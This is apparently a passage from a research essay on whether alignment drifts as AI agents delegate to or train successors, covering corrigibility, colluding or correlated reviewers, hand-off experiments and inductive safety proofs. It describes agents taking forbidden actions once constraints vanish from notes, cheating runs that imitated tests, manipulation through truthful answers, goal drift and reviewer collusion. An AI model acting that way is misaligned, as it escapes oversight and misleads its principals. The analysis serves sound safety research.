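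Harms hopes that training could get close enough, for two reasons. Corrigibility is a much simpler idea than human values, so training has a better chance of capturing at least part of it. A largely corrigible agent would also let its principal correct the remaining flaws, whereas agents with almost any other goal would protect that goal from change. For example, an agent that cares 60% about paperclips and 40% about staples would not want to stop caring about staples. Under Harms's plan, developers would very gradually expose a weak system to new situations, then slowly increase its intelligence. They would stop or partly reverse the process if the system behaved incorrigibly.

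The drawback is that such an AI is an amoral tool. Harms thinks that if its principal ordered a bioweapon, the AI should check repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences and then build one. His plan therefore depends heavily on who the principal is.

Harms still defends corrigibility as the target but has become more pessimistic about reaching it. Gillen convinced him that the basin picture obscures a difficulty, because two agents can be almost equally corrigible yet have completely different designs. Making a nearly corrigible neural network perfectly corrigible might require a new architecture, and a change that large could easily take it out of the basin. Harms also now expects developers to stop seeing flaws long before the AI is robustly corrigible.

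He also found a serious mistake in his own mathematics. He had proposed a quantity for an AI to maximise that would have rewarded it for ruining the universe, and none of the other researchers who read his work seemed to notice. The mistake doesn't refute the informal case for CAST, but it is a reason to be careful about trusting any formal definition of corrigibility, including one that a chain of agents would have to preserve.

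### How wide the basin is

Harms expects no basin around human values, since people with unusual preferences tend to defend them. Wei Dai argues in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* that corrigibility may need one anyway. An overseer can be wrong about her own values, perhaps because she has absorbed an ideology or refuses to hear arguments against her moral beliefs. She and her corrigible AI then act on a distorted version of her true values, if such values exist. Correcting the AI toward her restores her distortions, just as correcting an agent toward its delegator restores the delegator's. The pair will reach the right values only if there is a broad basin around those too. But then an AI that tried to learn human values directly could also start with errors and improve, so Christiano's argument would no longer favour corrigibility.

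One commenter guessed that such a basin exists if people are careful, but that it is very thick in some directions and very thin in others. In the commenter's view, good general principles of reasoning seem to be self-correcting, because people can observe which ones work in practice, but it is easier to be mistaken about a specific question of value. The commenter also thought it important for successive systems to aim at the same ideal, which is what people would value if they did more philosophy. If each system only built on the current best guess, the chain would follow a random walk. Dai doubted that people would be careful enough. He estimated that the equivalent of three people were working full-time on the relevant philosophical questions, and called this estimate generous.

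A delegation chain can serve its original principal faithfully even if her values are mistaken, so Dai's question is mostly about whether the outcome would be good rather than whether the chain drifts. The question is also relevant to drift if the principal would reject her present wishes on reflection, because it is then unclear which wishes to measure the agents against.

Armstrong thinks that an AI can't avoid this question by being corrigible. Suppose the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks his valet to educate him. The valet could emphasise administrative costs, health or animals, and each would fit something the billionaire already half believes. Forbidding lies and threats doesn't help much if an hour of pleasant conversation can convince anyone of anything. Armstrong concludes that strong corrigibility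 requires an AI to work out what people truly value, and that corrigibility adds little once the AI has done so. He thinks weaker versions could still be useful as training wheels for AI advisers while people work on the larger problem.

A commenter replied that corrigibility depends on motives as well as outcomes. A valet who brings up administrative costs because his employer is frugal is corrigible, and one who does so to make his own job easier isn't. Many different pieces of advice could then be corrigible, so corrigibility is broader than Armstrong suggests. But the same advice can come from either motive, which makes corrigibility harder to test for.

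### Reviewers with the same blind spot

Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of errors. If three reviewers miss errors independently, only 0.1% of errors get past all three. If they are copies of one model, they could all miss the same 10%. Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses, or 5% of all errors, come from a blind spot they all share, and the other misses are independent. Three reviewers together then miss about 5.01% of errors, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot can't bring this below 5%.

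Clymer's limit on correlated failures applies to this problem. A copy can catch a slip that another copy made by chance, but not a mistake that both would make. In a delegation chain, these shared mistakes build up undetected because every agent approves them.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes this problem in an economic model. In the model, alignment drifts faster when AI systems check one another than when humans check them, by a factor that represents correlated errors. The paper assumes, rather than shows experimentally, that this factor is much greater than 1. The model also describes a trap in which growing computing power makes AI checking cheaper than human checking, so firms deploy more AI with more confidence while its actual alignment falls.

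Reviewers may also collude with the agents they review. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists collusion as a possible failure when AI systems work on different parts of one task. It adds that collusion might occur even when the monitor is a non-agentic AI, one that doesn't pursue goals of its own.

Clymer proposes making secret cooperation difficult. Developers could give the agents different goals, restrict their communication and set up checks and balances, so that alarms go off if some agents misbehave and others don't. He points out that some dictators stay in power for years although nearly everyone would prefer to replace them, presumably because their opponents can't coordinate. He agrees with the objection that such a system is a stack of cards, and says he would much rather rely on alignment. Giving agents different goals is also hard to reconcile with wanting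 all of them to correct toward the same principal.

Developers can partly measure how correlated reviewers' mistakes are by planting errors and counting how many every reviewer misses. This reveals a shared blind spot only if the planted errors include the kind the reviewers miss, so the people planting them should probably not rely on the same model for ideas.

### Whether "corrigible enough" restarts the paradox

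A chain that corrects its errors needs agents that are corrigible enough to keep doing so. But "corrigible enough" is as vague as "acceptable", so someone could construct a new sorites:

(1) The first agent is corrigible enough to correct errors.

(2) If an agent is corrigible enough, then a successor barely less corrigible is corrigible enough too.

(3) So every agent in the chain is corrigible enough.

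In the discussion under *The limits of corrigibility*, Christiano suggested a definition of corrigibility with "no blurry ground". A user can ask her AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it says it wants to change her mind about something, she can tell it not to, and a corrigible AI will stop. If it answers dishonestly, related questions will probably expose an inconsistency unless it constructs an elaborate set of lies. Enough of these tests should show whether the AI is corrigible or is working hard to deceive her. If there is nothing in between, no small loss can turn a corrigible agent into a deceptive one, and the series of small steps that a sorites argument requires doesn't exist.

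But there seem to be cases in between. Armstrong replied that it is trivial to mislead people with truthful answers. A manipulative valet could truthfully say that he was helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities. Another commenter imagined an AI that is completely honest but slightly overrates certain kinds of moral argument. It could answer every question truthfully and still talk its user into the wrong values.

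Defining "corrigible enough" by a numerical threshold avoids the vagueness. If each hand-off adds at most 0.02 of new error and the basin has a radius of 0.15, each agent must remove at least 0.02/0.15, or about 13.3%, of the error it inherits. A drop from 14% to 13% is then enough to make an agent fail the condition, so premise (2) is false and the paradox does not restart.

The agents' ability to correct errors can still erode. Suppose the first hand-off removes 20% of the inherited error, the second removes 19%, and so on down to zero. The chain starts with a margin of almost seven percentage points and loses it by the eighth hand-off. The score passes 0.15 at step 14 and 0.40 at step 29, compared with steps 8 and 21 for a chain with no correction. A margin in the ability to correct errors therefore delays failure, just as a margin in alignment does.

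Error correction can do more if the agents also repair their ability to correct errors. Suppose each hand-off restores a quarter of what the correction rate has lost from its original 20%, then lowers the rate by one percentage point. The shortfall settles at four points, so the agents always remove at least 16% of the error they inherit, and the misalignment score never exceeds 0.125. The rate of repair could erode too, in which case the same difficulty would return one level further up, though presumably later in the chain.

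One way to stop this regress is to have a judge that doesn't change along with the agents. Byrnes suggests saving a copy of the present agent, running it from time to time to inspect its successors, and letting it undo any changes it considers harmful. Unlike a delegator, the saved copy would judge every successor by the same standard.

A commenter on *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* looked for a fixed standard for humans as well. The commenter worried that a long series of changes, each of which seemed good to the people alive at the time, might end with everyone content to sit with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre. Those people would have no complaints, so asking them would not reveal the problem. As a tie-breaker, the commenter proposed preferring the path on which humans could still survive as hunter-gatherers, which is a crude standard but one that doesn't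 change with people's opinions.

A saved copy of the original agent shares any blind spots the original had, and it may not understand a far more capable successor.

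## What experiments with chains of language models show

How far a chain drifts depends on how much each hand-off loses and how much inherited error the next agent removes. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers measured such losses by passing a text, task, constraint or goal through repeated language-model steps. The studies discussed here show how models lose these simpler things from one step to the next, and sometimes what stops the loss, but none follows alignment through several generations of successors.

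### Repeated translation and editing

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small language models play a version of the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. In the simplest setup, one model translated a short English text into another language and back, 100 times in a row. After each round, another model judged what share of the facts in the new version agreed with the original.

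In the original version of one news story, a lorry driver paid a fine because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After ten translations into Thai and back, a bus received the fine. After 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation because a large rock had hit it and caused an explosion.

The factual score fell much faster with some languages than with others. On news articles, the score of Llama 3.1 8B fell at an average rate of 0.004 per round with French and 0.018 with Thai. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 0.007 and 0.038. In three further tests, two or three models shared the work, and each round passed the text through two or four other languages. The chain with four languages lost facts fastest of the three, scoring 0.054 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100.

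If the original text scores 1, that last chain lost about 0.095 per round over the first ten rounds and almost nothing per round after that. Mohamed and colleagues give its average rate as 0.038, which can't be a simple average over all 100 rounds, since that would be just under 0.01. Their rates are therefore useful for comparing languages but not for predicting a chain's final score.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested a more varied set of 19 mostly newer models on office-style work in 52 fields. They paired every editing task with its reverse. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one. A perfect model would return the original ledger. The model received each instruction in a fresh session, and ten round trips made a chain of 20 interactions. The score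 measures how similar the final document is to the original, out of 100.

On average, the models lost half of the content by the end, and the best three lost about a quarter. The last column of this table shows what the final score would have been if every round trip had preserved the same share as the first.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 | After 20, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
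| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39.4 |

All five models did better than a constant rate of loss would predict, so their losses slowed. But the first result predicted the last one poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions and nearly 16 points apart after 20.

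The decline looks smooth in these averages, as in the running example, but not in most individual runs. Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the total loss came from a few round trips that each lost at least ten points. In between, the models often returned the document almost intact. The stronger models had large failures later and less often, but they were no better at avoiding small errors. A developer who argued that each version was barely worse than the last would therefore often be wrong.

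Claude Opus 4.6 had a large failure in the first round trip in 13.7% of runs. If every later round trip had carried the same independent risk, 77% of runs would have had at least one large failure by the end, but only 49.7% did. The risk may fall as a run goes on, or some documents may be harder than others and fail early.

Neither study measures alignment. A model that garbles a ledger may still be trying to do what the user wants. The errors were also in the documents, not the models. When one model handles every step, it does not change along the chain, whereas a successor trained by a flawed agent may itself be flawed.

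### Whether the losses level off

The four-language translation chain's score levelled off at 0.04 only because it was close to its minimum, where any score has to stop falling. A chain can also level off close to where it started. When Mohamed and colleagues set the randomness of Llama's output close to zero, its French translations lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then held steady. At the highest randomness they tried, accuracy kept falling. This test used only 30 articles and one language.

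A steady score doesn't prove that the text has stopped changing, because two versions could each keep 4% of the original facts and have nothing else in common. But the lorry story does seem to have partly settled. Its 50th and 100th versions both include a compensation payment and an explosion, neither of which is in the original. This is roughly what we would see if a chain drifted toward a stable end state nobody intended, although one story is weak evidence.

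When models rephrased articles instead of translating them, factual accuracy had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. Laban and colleagues extended their editing chains to 100 interactions for four models. GPT-5.4's score fell to 72.9 after 20 interactions, 66.2 after 50 and 58.7 after 100. The decline slowed from about 1.4 points per interaction over the first 20 to less than 0.2 after that, but the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. 100 interactions are too few to show whether the score would eventually settle at, say, 50 or keep falling toward zero.

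Whether alignment loss levels off along a chain matters less to a developer than whether it levels off within the margin she can accept, because a chain would also be stable if all its agents had settled on the same wrong goal.

### A million steps with voting

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) corrected errors at every step of the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

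A fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini handled each move. The model received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current arrangement of disks, and returned the next move and the new arrangement. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

Suppose a single answer is correct with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with one another. If the winner must be k votes ahead, the correct answer wins with probability

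1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The model's error rate was roughly 1 in 1,000 when it gave short answers. At exactly that rate, the formula gives:

| Votes ahead | Chance of an error at one step | Chance of no error in the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The table assumes that the answers go wrong independently, which was nearly true here. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never failed both times on the same step. But in the full run, a few steps were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This reduced the number of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. More votes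 would not have corrected an error that all the answers shared.

Voting kept new errors out of the chain, but it could not have removed one that got through, because each call received only the current arrangement. If a wrong arrangement had won a vote, later calls would have continued from it. In the inequality for error correction, this system makes δ, the new error per hand-off, almost zero but does not reduce ρ, the share of inherited error that survives.

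Uncorrected documents in the editing chains lost a quarter of their content in 20 interactions, while the corrected puzzle had no remaining errors after a million steps. But the tasks are very different. A Hanoi move has one right answer under the strategy that the researchers supplied, so the system can count identical votes. Two good edits of a report may share few sentences, and there is often no agreed answer to what a principal would want in a situation she has never considered.

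### Constraints that no longer constrain

A fairer comparison would keep the task the same and change only the correction. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with office tasks in which an agent needs permission before acting.

In one example, the task is to send a summary to a vendor, but company policy requires a security review first. A reviewing agent notices that the approval is missing. The hand-off note still mentions the missing approval but leaves out the instruction to stop, and describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't delay the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

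The main experiment had 1,296 episodes across six model configurations, and in every episode the reviewing agent had correctly spotted the problem. When the note stated the constraint directly, the next agent never chose a forbidden action. When the note left approval for someone later to resolve, the constraint lost its force in 76.7% of cases, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%.

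Notes that had supposedly passed through several rounds of summarising lost the constraint 97.2% of the time. However, a single model response simulated all of those rounds, so the result doesn't show how much each round lost.

Sun and colleagues then took 64 notes, most of them damaged, and compared ways of dealing with the problem:

| Remedy | Note still tells the agent to stop | Agent recognises the constraint | Agent chooses a forbidden action |
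|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Restore the full constraint in the note | 100% (by design) | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Tell the agent to check for authorisation | 4.7% | 77.3% | 1.6% |

Both remedies almost eliminated forbidden actions, but only the first repaired the note. If the agent in the last row passed the same note to a third agent without the reminder to check, the third agent could easily make the mistake the second one avoided. Someone who counted only forbidden actions would think the chain was working properly. Similarly, in another test, light summarising removed the constraint from a quarter of the notes, but no agent did anything forbidden.

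The researchers repaired the notes by copying the constraint from the original record. This is correction toward the principal, and an agent several levels down can do it only with access to that record. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) describes another 2026 study in which a separate channel for constraints restored those lost when a system compressed its context.

The percentages probably overstate how often ordinary products lose constraints, because Sun and colleagues wrote the hand-off conditions to put pressure on the constraint. They also told the acting agent to treat the note as authoritative and that caveats alone were no reason to stop. Losing a constraint is also different from losing alignment, since the acting agent may have been willing to obey a rule that it never received as a rule, like the subagent that booked the cheapest flights in the conference example.

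### Goals inherited from another model

Researchers have also tested whether agents keep a goal they were explicitly given. In a simulation by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (*Technical Report*, 2025), an agent manages a stock portfolio. It is instructed either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, while emails and news stories push it toward the other goal. The drift score compares its investments with those it makes without this pressure. If it would normally put 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its assigned goal but puts in only 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2.

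After 30 steps, four models from 2024 had scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling them that this was their only goal greatly reduced the drift. The models had more difficulty returning to their main goal after pursuing a temporary one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64. Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that agents drift because they imitate the pattern of their earlier actions.

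A year later, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that newer models barely drifted over 30 steps of the same kind of pressure. They then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. The new model could read the original instructions and 30 steps of GPT-4o mini's behaviour, and it managed the portfolio for ten more steps.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown no drift on their own, generally continued in the wrong direction and made the drift worse. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the original goal. A developer who tested each model only from a fresh start would have missed this difference.

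In a harder version, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary goal of low emissions for 32 steps, then ran for ten more steps in which it should have returned to pursuing profit. Of the models that took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently removed all the drift within ten steps. Most of the others recognised that the goal was now profit and invested new money accordingly, so they added little or no new error, but much of the old error remained because they didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited.

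This experiment comes closest to testing whether an agent corrects what it inherits, and the results depend heavily on the model. But it has only one hand-off, so it can't show whether a third agent would do better or worse. Menon and colleagues used ten random variations of each trading experiment, and many models' results differed a lot across them.

In both studies, the goal came from a prompt, and every agent could go back and read it. Arike and colleagues say that they did not study goals that a model acquires in training. A successor that learned a distorted goal from its trainer might have no original instruction to return to.

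### One model training another

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and power seeking, in small open models. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again.

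For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model came close to the released Opus 4.8 on the same ten behaviours, though Chen and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the model is aligned overall.

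An AI system can therefore make another model better behaved, at least in ways that existing tests can measure, so the alignment loss at a hand-off can be negative. But the newly trained model never trains another one, so the chain has only one link. The repeated attempts don't form a longer chain, because each began with the same untrained model.

The rules also barred agents from training the small models to copy their answers, which would have been the most direct way to pass on their faults. The researchers measured improvement with fixed tests, so an agent with slightly wrong values could not simply approve a model that shared them. Monitoring still found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, such as building training data to imitate the tests, and the researchers excluded those runs.

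Much of alignment research has no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks that are hard to supervise, people and AI agents could miss the same systematic errors. They would then train agent N+1, wrongly believe it was aligned, and rely on it for the next step. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and the work by Chen and colleagues can't settle it because they deliberately chose failures that public tests already measure.

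In a direct experiment, each newly trained model would train the next, for perhaps ten generations, and every generation would take the same hidden tests. The experiment would also need a second set of chains in which the original researchers corrected each model before it trained its successor.

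## What an induction hypothesis must contain to rule out drift

A developer who tested ten generations of models would still have to infer how the eleventh behaves. To cover a whole chain, the developer needs an induction step that works, and people who verify computer programs often find that the obvious step does not work.

### Strengthening a property until it reproduces itself

The earlier proof by induction showed that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Suppose someone tries to prove only that their sum is always a perfect square. This is true, but the induction step fails. If all we knew about the sum of the first three odd numbers was that it is a square, it could be 16, and adding the next odd number, 7, would give 23, which isn't a square. The stronger claim that the sum is exactly n² is easier to prove because it does carry over from each step to the next.

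Program loops cause the same difficulty. Suppose a program keeps a balance y and a daily deposit x, both starting at 1. Each day it adds x to y and then raises x by 1. The balance never falls below 1, but "y is at least 1" doesn't work as an induction hypothesis. It permits a state the program never reaches, with y = 1 and x = −10, from which the next balance would be −9.

The remedy is to add a claim about x, which matters here only because it determines how y changes. If y is at least 1 and x is at least 0, then y + x is at least 1 and x + 1 is at least 0, so both claims hold again the next day. Verifiers call such a property an inductive invariant.

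The code of this loop stays the same while it runs, but a delegation chain in which each agent trains the next is more like a program that rewrites itself. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin explains that such programs have been hard to reason about in this way because the meaning of their code can change during execution. Amin proposes that every modification carry a proof, so that it would be possible to prove properties of the whole system.

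### Why "acceptable" does not reproduce itself

"Acceptable" fails as an induction hypothesis because some acceptable agents would produce acceptable successors and others wouldn't. "Is a perfect square" fails for the same reason. Setting an exact limit of 0.15 doesn't help, since agent 7 in the running example meets it and agent 8 doesn't.

An agent with a good score can also have a bad disposition. It might score 0 but have no interest in checking what it builds, just as an account might have a balance of 1 but fall to −9 after a deposit of −10. The hypothesis must therefore describe both the present agent's score and whatever determines the next agent's score.

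### A condition well inside the safe region

The condition should set an exact limit some way below the borderline cases, such as 0.12. A developer whose measurements can be wrong by 0.02 might then pass an agent whose true score is 0.14, which is still clearly acceptable. With a limit of 0.15, she might pass one at 0.17, which is not clearly acceptable. Reviewers also need this margin because a correct verdict right at the edge is partly luck, which is the reasoning behind margin-for-error principles.

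Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, bases a safety check on such a margin. Suppose a system is a distance m from the nearest unsafe behaviour, and changing its parameters by an amount d moves its behaviour by at most L × d. Then no change smaller than m/L can make it unsafe. With m = 0.15 and L = 3, for example, every change smaller than 0.05 is safe. Scrivens tried the check on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The check accepted 35.2% of the safe changes, and it would accept no unsafe ones if the estimates of L were right.

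The limit of 0.05 applies to the total change from the system whose margin someone measured. If a developer instead measured the change from each newly accepted system, without working out that system's remaining margin, she would again be relying on a tolerance principle.

### The right comparison

The induction hypothesis must compare each agent with the original principal's wishes, because comparing it only with its predecessor permits unlimited drift. Medical regulators call this problem "bio-creep". *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Feng and colleagues on updates to medical prediction software. If a regulator approves each update because it is not much worse than the last approved version, the software can deteriorate with every approval.

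Choosing the right starting point doesn't help if the developer measures the wrong thing. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, construct a chain of programs in which every update passes the test and every update makes the program worse. The test has a time limit. With ten tasks, the first program solves all ten but takes too long, so its test score is 0. Each update makes the program solve one more task quickly and give up on another:

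| Updates | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

None of these programs tries to cheat. A developer who looked only at the test would have a valid proof by induction that the score never falls, but the proof would be about the wrong score. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how fast such drift could grow if the system adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

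### Checking for the whole condition

A successor must also be willing and able to check the agents it builds, and it must check them for this same willingness and ability. Otherwise the first agent could build a well-behaved successor that doesn't check the third agent carefully. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) states the general rule that any property used in an argument for stability must itself be stable. If honesty keeps the agents cautious, honesty must persist, and so must whatever keeps them honest. The developer must keep adding properties to the induction hypothesis until it includes everything it depends on.

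Testing a successor doesn't automatically test the process that made it. Wu and colleagues distinguish a certificate for one trained model from a certificate for a training procedure. The first guarantees nothing about the next model the same procedure produces. A developer who has tested agent 5 thoroughly therefore knows something about how it behaves, but perhaps very little about how well it would train agent 6.

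Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic check that always finishes can approve every real improvement and nothing else, if it has to work for all possible programs. For any such check, someone could write a program that runs the check on its own code, then fails at its task if approved and succeeds if rejected, so either verdict is wrong. Adding randomness with a limited error rate doesn't avoid the problem. Keeping the check's code secret makes such a program harder to write, but it doesn't make the check perfect.

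The condition should therefore require only that agents never approve a bad successor, and the developer should expect them to reject some good ones. The theorem doesn't apply to a check that consults a person, and Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the loop.

### The chance of failure over the whole chain

Even a careful check sometimes makes mistakes, so the argument has to limit the chance of a mistake anywhere in the chain. Wu and colleagues do this with an error budget. Their method lets attempt k use up at most

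δ / (k(k + 1))

of a total allowance δ. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the terms cancel in pairs, and the sum never exceeds δ. If δ is 5%, the first attempt may have a 2.5% chance of approving a change that is no improvement, the second about 0.8% and the tenth about 0.05%. Rejected proposals count as attempts too. As with the earlier limit on rare failures, the mistakes need not be independent.

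Without a budget like this, mistakes are common. In one simulation, a system accepted changes after a quick comparison on eight tasks. In 76.5% of 2,000 40-round runs, it accepted at least one change that was no improvement.

Under a strict budget, later approvals require more comparisons. Suppose a change raises the average score by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the developer wants a 90% chance of accepting it. With δ at 5%, about 2,400 comparisons are enough at the first attempt and about 5,000 at the hundredth, according to a formula from Wu and colleagues.

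Scrivens argues that a gate can reject far more safe changes if it only classifies changes as safe or unsafe than if it can prove them safe. When safe and unsafe changes look partly alike, a classifier that rejects more unsafe changes also rejects more safe ones. In one calculation, the gate's rates of wrongly accepting unsafe changes must add up to no more than 1 over a million steps. Under that limit, even the best classifier accepts about 87 of a million safe changes, while a gate that can prove changes safe accepts about 500,000.

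These two results are compatible because Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe changes stay about equally hard to tell apart, while Wu and colleagues let the gate gather more evidence about each later change, which makes safe changes easier to tell from unsafe ones. Developers could do this for a chain of agents only if they could keep running more tests that represent what the principal wants.

### Four ways to complete the step

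The table gives four induction hypotheses that do carry over from each agent to the next, assuming the first agent scores 0. As before, m(n) is the misalignment score of agent n.

| Method | Hypothesis about agent n | Why it also holds for agent n+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact preservation | m(n) ≤ m(0) | m(n+1) ≤ m(n) ≤ m(0) |
| Finite loss budget | m(n) ≤ 0.05 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) | adding 0.05/2ⁿ⁺¹ gives 0.05 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹) |
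| Correction stronger than disturbance | m(n) ≤ 0.12 | 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.116, which is below 0.12 |
| Cap on chain length | m(n) ≤ 0.02n, with n at most 7 | 0.02n + 0.02 = 0.02(n + 1), which is at most 0.14 |

Agents can realistically preserve some things exactly. For example, an agent can copy the principal's written instructions letter for letter, and the next agent can compare the copy with the original. However, the next agent may still interpret the same words differently.

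Preserving behaviour exactly would take something like a Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Moser and colleagues show that any machine that requires this kind of proof before each change misses infinitely many real improvements. To prove that a new program is better, the machine may have to prove that the old one never finishes its task, and no fixed proof system can prove every true statement of that sort.

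Wu and colleagues replace the proof with statistical evidence. If their tests are valid and use a fixed measure, then with probability at least 1 − δ every accepted change is a real improvement. When they trained an image classifier this way, one change passed the tests and the next failed. Two attempts show that people can run the procedure, but not how often it errs over a long chain.

If hand-off k may lose at most 0.05/2ᵏ, the total loss stays within a finite budget of 0.05. "Scores at most 0.05" is then true of every agent, but it isn't an inductive invariant, because an agent at exactly 0.05 satisfies it and any further loss would violate it. The hypothesis must also state how much of the budget the chain has already used. The allowance shrinks quickly, from 0.025 at the first hand-off to less than 0.00005 at the tenth. The running example exceeds the allowance at the second hand-off,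 where it loses 0.02 but may lose only 0.0125. A more generous schedule is possible, but one like 0.02/k would fail because its sum diverges.

The table's hypothesis for correction is incomplete in the same way as "y is at least 1". It relies on the assumption that every hand-off removes at least a fifth of the inherited error and adds no more than 0.02. A usable hypothesis must include the condition that agent n will carry out such a hand-off and that its successor will too.

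Capping the chain's length requires the least from the agents, who don't have to correct anything as long as no hand-off loses more than 0.02 and someone stops the chain after seven hand-offs. The principal can then examine the last agent, and if she restores its score to 0, the count can start again. For a much longer chain, the loss at each hand-off must be correspondingly smaller.

### Negligible differences in cryptography

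Cryptographers routinely add up many tiny differences. Suppose a program expands a short secret key into 1,000 blocks of data that should look random. To show that an attacker can't distinguish them from truly random blocks, a cryptographer imagines a series of sequences called hybrids. Hybrid 0 consists entirely of the program's blocks. Hybrid 1 replaces the first block with a truly random one, hybrid 2 replaces the first two, and hybrid 1,000 is completely random.

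The hybrid argument in cryptography resembles a sorites, but its bound grows with the number of steps. If no practical attacker can distinguish neighbouring hybrids with an advantage of more than ε over guessing, none can distinguish the two ends of a 1,000-step chain with an advantage of more than 1,000ε.

A quantity is negligible in the cryptographer's sense if, as the key gets longer, it eventually becomes smaller than 1 divided by any polynomial in the key's length. Multiplying a negligible quantity by a polynomial leaves it negligible, so the hybrid argument works for polynomially many steps. For example, if ε, the limit on the difference at each step, is 2⁻¹²⁸, then the limit on the total difference after about a trillion steps is still only about 2⁻⁸⁸. The argument gives no protection over 2¹²⁸ steps, because the limit on the total is then 1.

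Even in cryptography, "the difference so far is negligible" is a bad induction hypothesis. If step i is completely insecure when the key is exactly i bits long and perfectly secure otherwise, an attacker's advantage at each step is negligible, since it is zero for all longer keys. But if there are as many steps as bits in the key, every key length has one insecure step. Cryptographers avoid this by proving a single limit ε that covers all the steps. A developer likewise needs one limit that covers all the hand-offs she allows, because separate assurances that each loss is "small" are not enough.

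The comparison with cryptography doesn't extend to the size of the loss. Cryptographers can make ε smaller by using a longer key, but nobody knows a similar way to reduce the alignment loss when one AI system trains another.

### Parikh's feasible numbers

In 1971 the logician Rohit Parikh investigated what happens if people accept a tolerance principle but only write short proofs. He added the word "feasible" to ordinary arithmetic. Zero is feasible, and if a number is feasible, so is the next one, but a certain enormous number is not. These rules contradict one another, as the premises of a sorites do. Parikh proved that if the number is large enough, every proof of the contradiction is too long for anyone to write down. Shorter proofs that use "feasible" never reach a false conclusion in ordinary arithmetic.

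Parikh doesn't allow induction on the word "feasible". If he did, a few lines would prove that every number is feasible, as in the three-line argument. His work therefore doesn't seem to support the claim that one more hand-off never matters.

The forbidden number must also be far larger than anyone could count to, because a proof need not go through the hand-offs one at a time. If one hand-off never makes an acceptable agent unacceptable, then two never do, since two are one followed by another. By the same reasoning, neither do four, eight, sixteen or thirty-two. Five short inferences therefore take us past agent 21, and twenty would cover more than a million hand-offs, so limiting the length of the argument doesn't limit the length of the chain in the same way. Dean and Sanders mention a related argument by Dean that the sorites relies on features of mathematical notation.

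Parikh's result helps explain why a tolerance principle can be harmless when the bad cases are an enormous number of steps away, but in the running example they are 21 hand-offs away.

### Agents that have to trust their own reasoning

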